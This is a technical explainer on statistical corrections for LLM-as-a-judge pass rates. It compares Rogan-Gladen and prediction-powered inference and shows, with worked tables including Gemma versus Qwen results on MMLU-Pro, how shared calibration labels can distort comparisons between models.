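| True pass rate | Judge's raw score | Prediction-powered, untuned | Rogan-Gladen |
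|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 56% | 60% |
| 90% | 84% | 74% | 90% |

Prediction-powered inference subtracts ten points, the amount by which the judge scored the old model too high. But the judge scores the model with a 60% pass rate only six points too high, and it scores the model with a 90% pass rate six points too low. Subtracting ten points from the second model's score increases its error from six points to sixteen.

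Rogan-Gladen gives the right pass rate because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on how many answers are good. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the tested model's true pass rate was 50%. When they varied the pass rate in the calibration data from 25% to 75%, Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased while the other methods didn't.

This is the best reason to use Rogan-Gladen despite its wide margins. If the developer has fresh human labels for a random sample of the tested model's answers, the tuned prediction-powered method is better. With old labels, the developer has to assume that the judge's error rates on good and bad answers are the same for the new model as for the old one. Lee and colleagues warn that differences in length, style or type of prompt can break this assumption.

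### When the judge's errors differ between models

Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 60%, but one writes longer answers. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.70 for the concise model but only 0.60 for the wordy one, because it accepts more bad answers when they are long. The developer has one pooled correction for all models, based on a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70:

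| | Concise model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's raw score | 66% | 70% |
| Pooled correction | 60% | 66.7% |
| Correction with the model's own error rates | 60% | 60% |

The pooled correction turns a false gap of four points into one of 6.7, because it divides the gap by J. Drawing half of the calibration set from each model would make the gap even larger. The estimated specificity would then be 0.65, and the corrected scores would be 56.4% for the concise model and 63.6% for the wordy one.

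Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that any method that shares calibration labels between models in this way magnifies such differences by 1/J. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with known answers. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets:

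| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered (tuned), labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

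In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The tuned prediction-powered method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true difference. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, so this estimate relied almost entirely on the human labels. The labelled questions may have happened to favour Gemma.

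Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing any labels. If the values clearly differ, the developer shouldn't share labels. In biology, the values clearly differed. In maths, the interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero, yet the shared correction still gave a wrong result with high confidence.

This check needs many labels. For the concise and wordy models, J is 0.60 and 0.50. With 200 labels for each, the margin on the difference is about 0.17, so the developer would usually miss the difference. The pooled correction can also be wrong when the values of J are equal. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.95 and its specificity 0.65 for a third model, J would still be 0.60, but a true pass rate of 60% would come out as 68.3% after the pooled correction. It therefore makes sense to compare sensitivity and specificity separately too.

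### Labels for each model

If the developer knows why the errors differ, they may still be able to share labels. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting the score within each group and then combining the corrected scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly lets a judge's error rates vary between kinds of output. Grouping by length works for the wordy model only if length explains the whole difference in specificity. If the judge also favours the model's style, some of the error remains. Each group also needs enough labels of its own.

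Adjusting for length without human labels is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between length and human scores in SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries. Removing the effect of length made it harder to identify the best summaries. The same adjustment helped on another benchmark, where people didn't share the judge's preference for length.

The more dependable remedy is to label a random sample of answers from every model and correct each model's score with its own labels. This works whatever the reason for the judge's errors, but the number of labels grows with the number of models. At 200 labels per model, ten models need 2,000 labels, compared with 200 for a pooled correction, and every new model needs another 200.

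Even then, the comparison may not be very precise. With 200 labels and 5,000 judge verdicts for each model, the tuned method has a margin of 5.4 points for the concise model and 5.8 for the wordy one. The margin on the difference is 7.9 points, so the comparison would usually miss a true difference of three or four points. Reducing that margin to three points would take about 1,500 labels per model. Asking both models the same questions helps if they tend to succeed on the same ones, because the variation that the choice of questions adds to both scores then cancels out.

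A developer with a small budget could collect human labels only for answers from the models with the highest raw judge scores. This can miss a good model that the judge underrates, so the cutoff should be generous. For models without labels, the developer should report the raw score as the judge's pass rate and make no claim about how people would have graded the answers.
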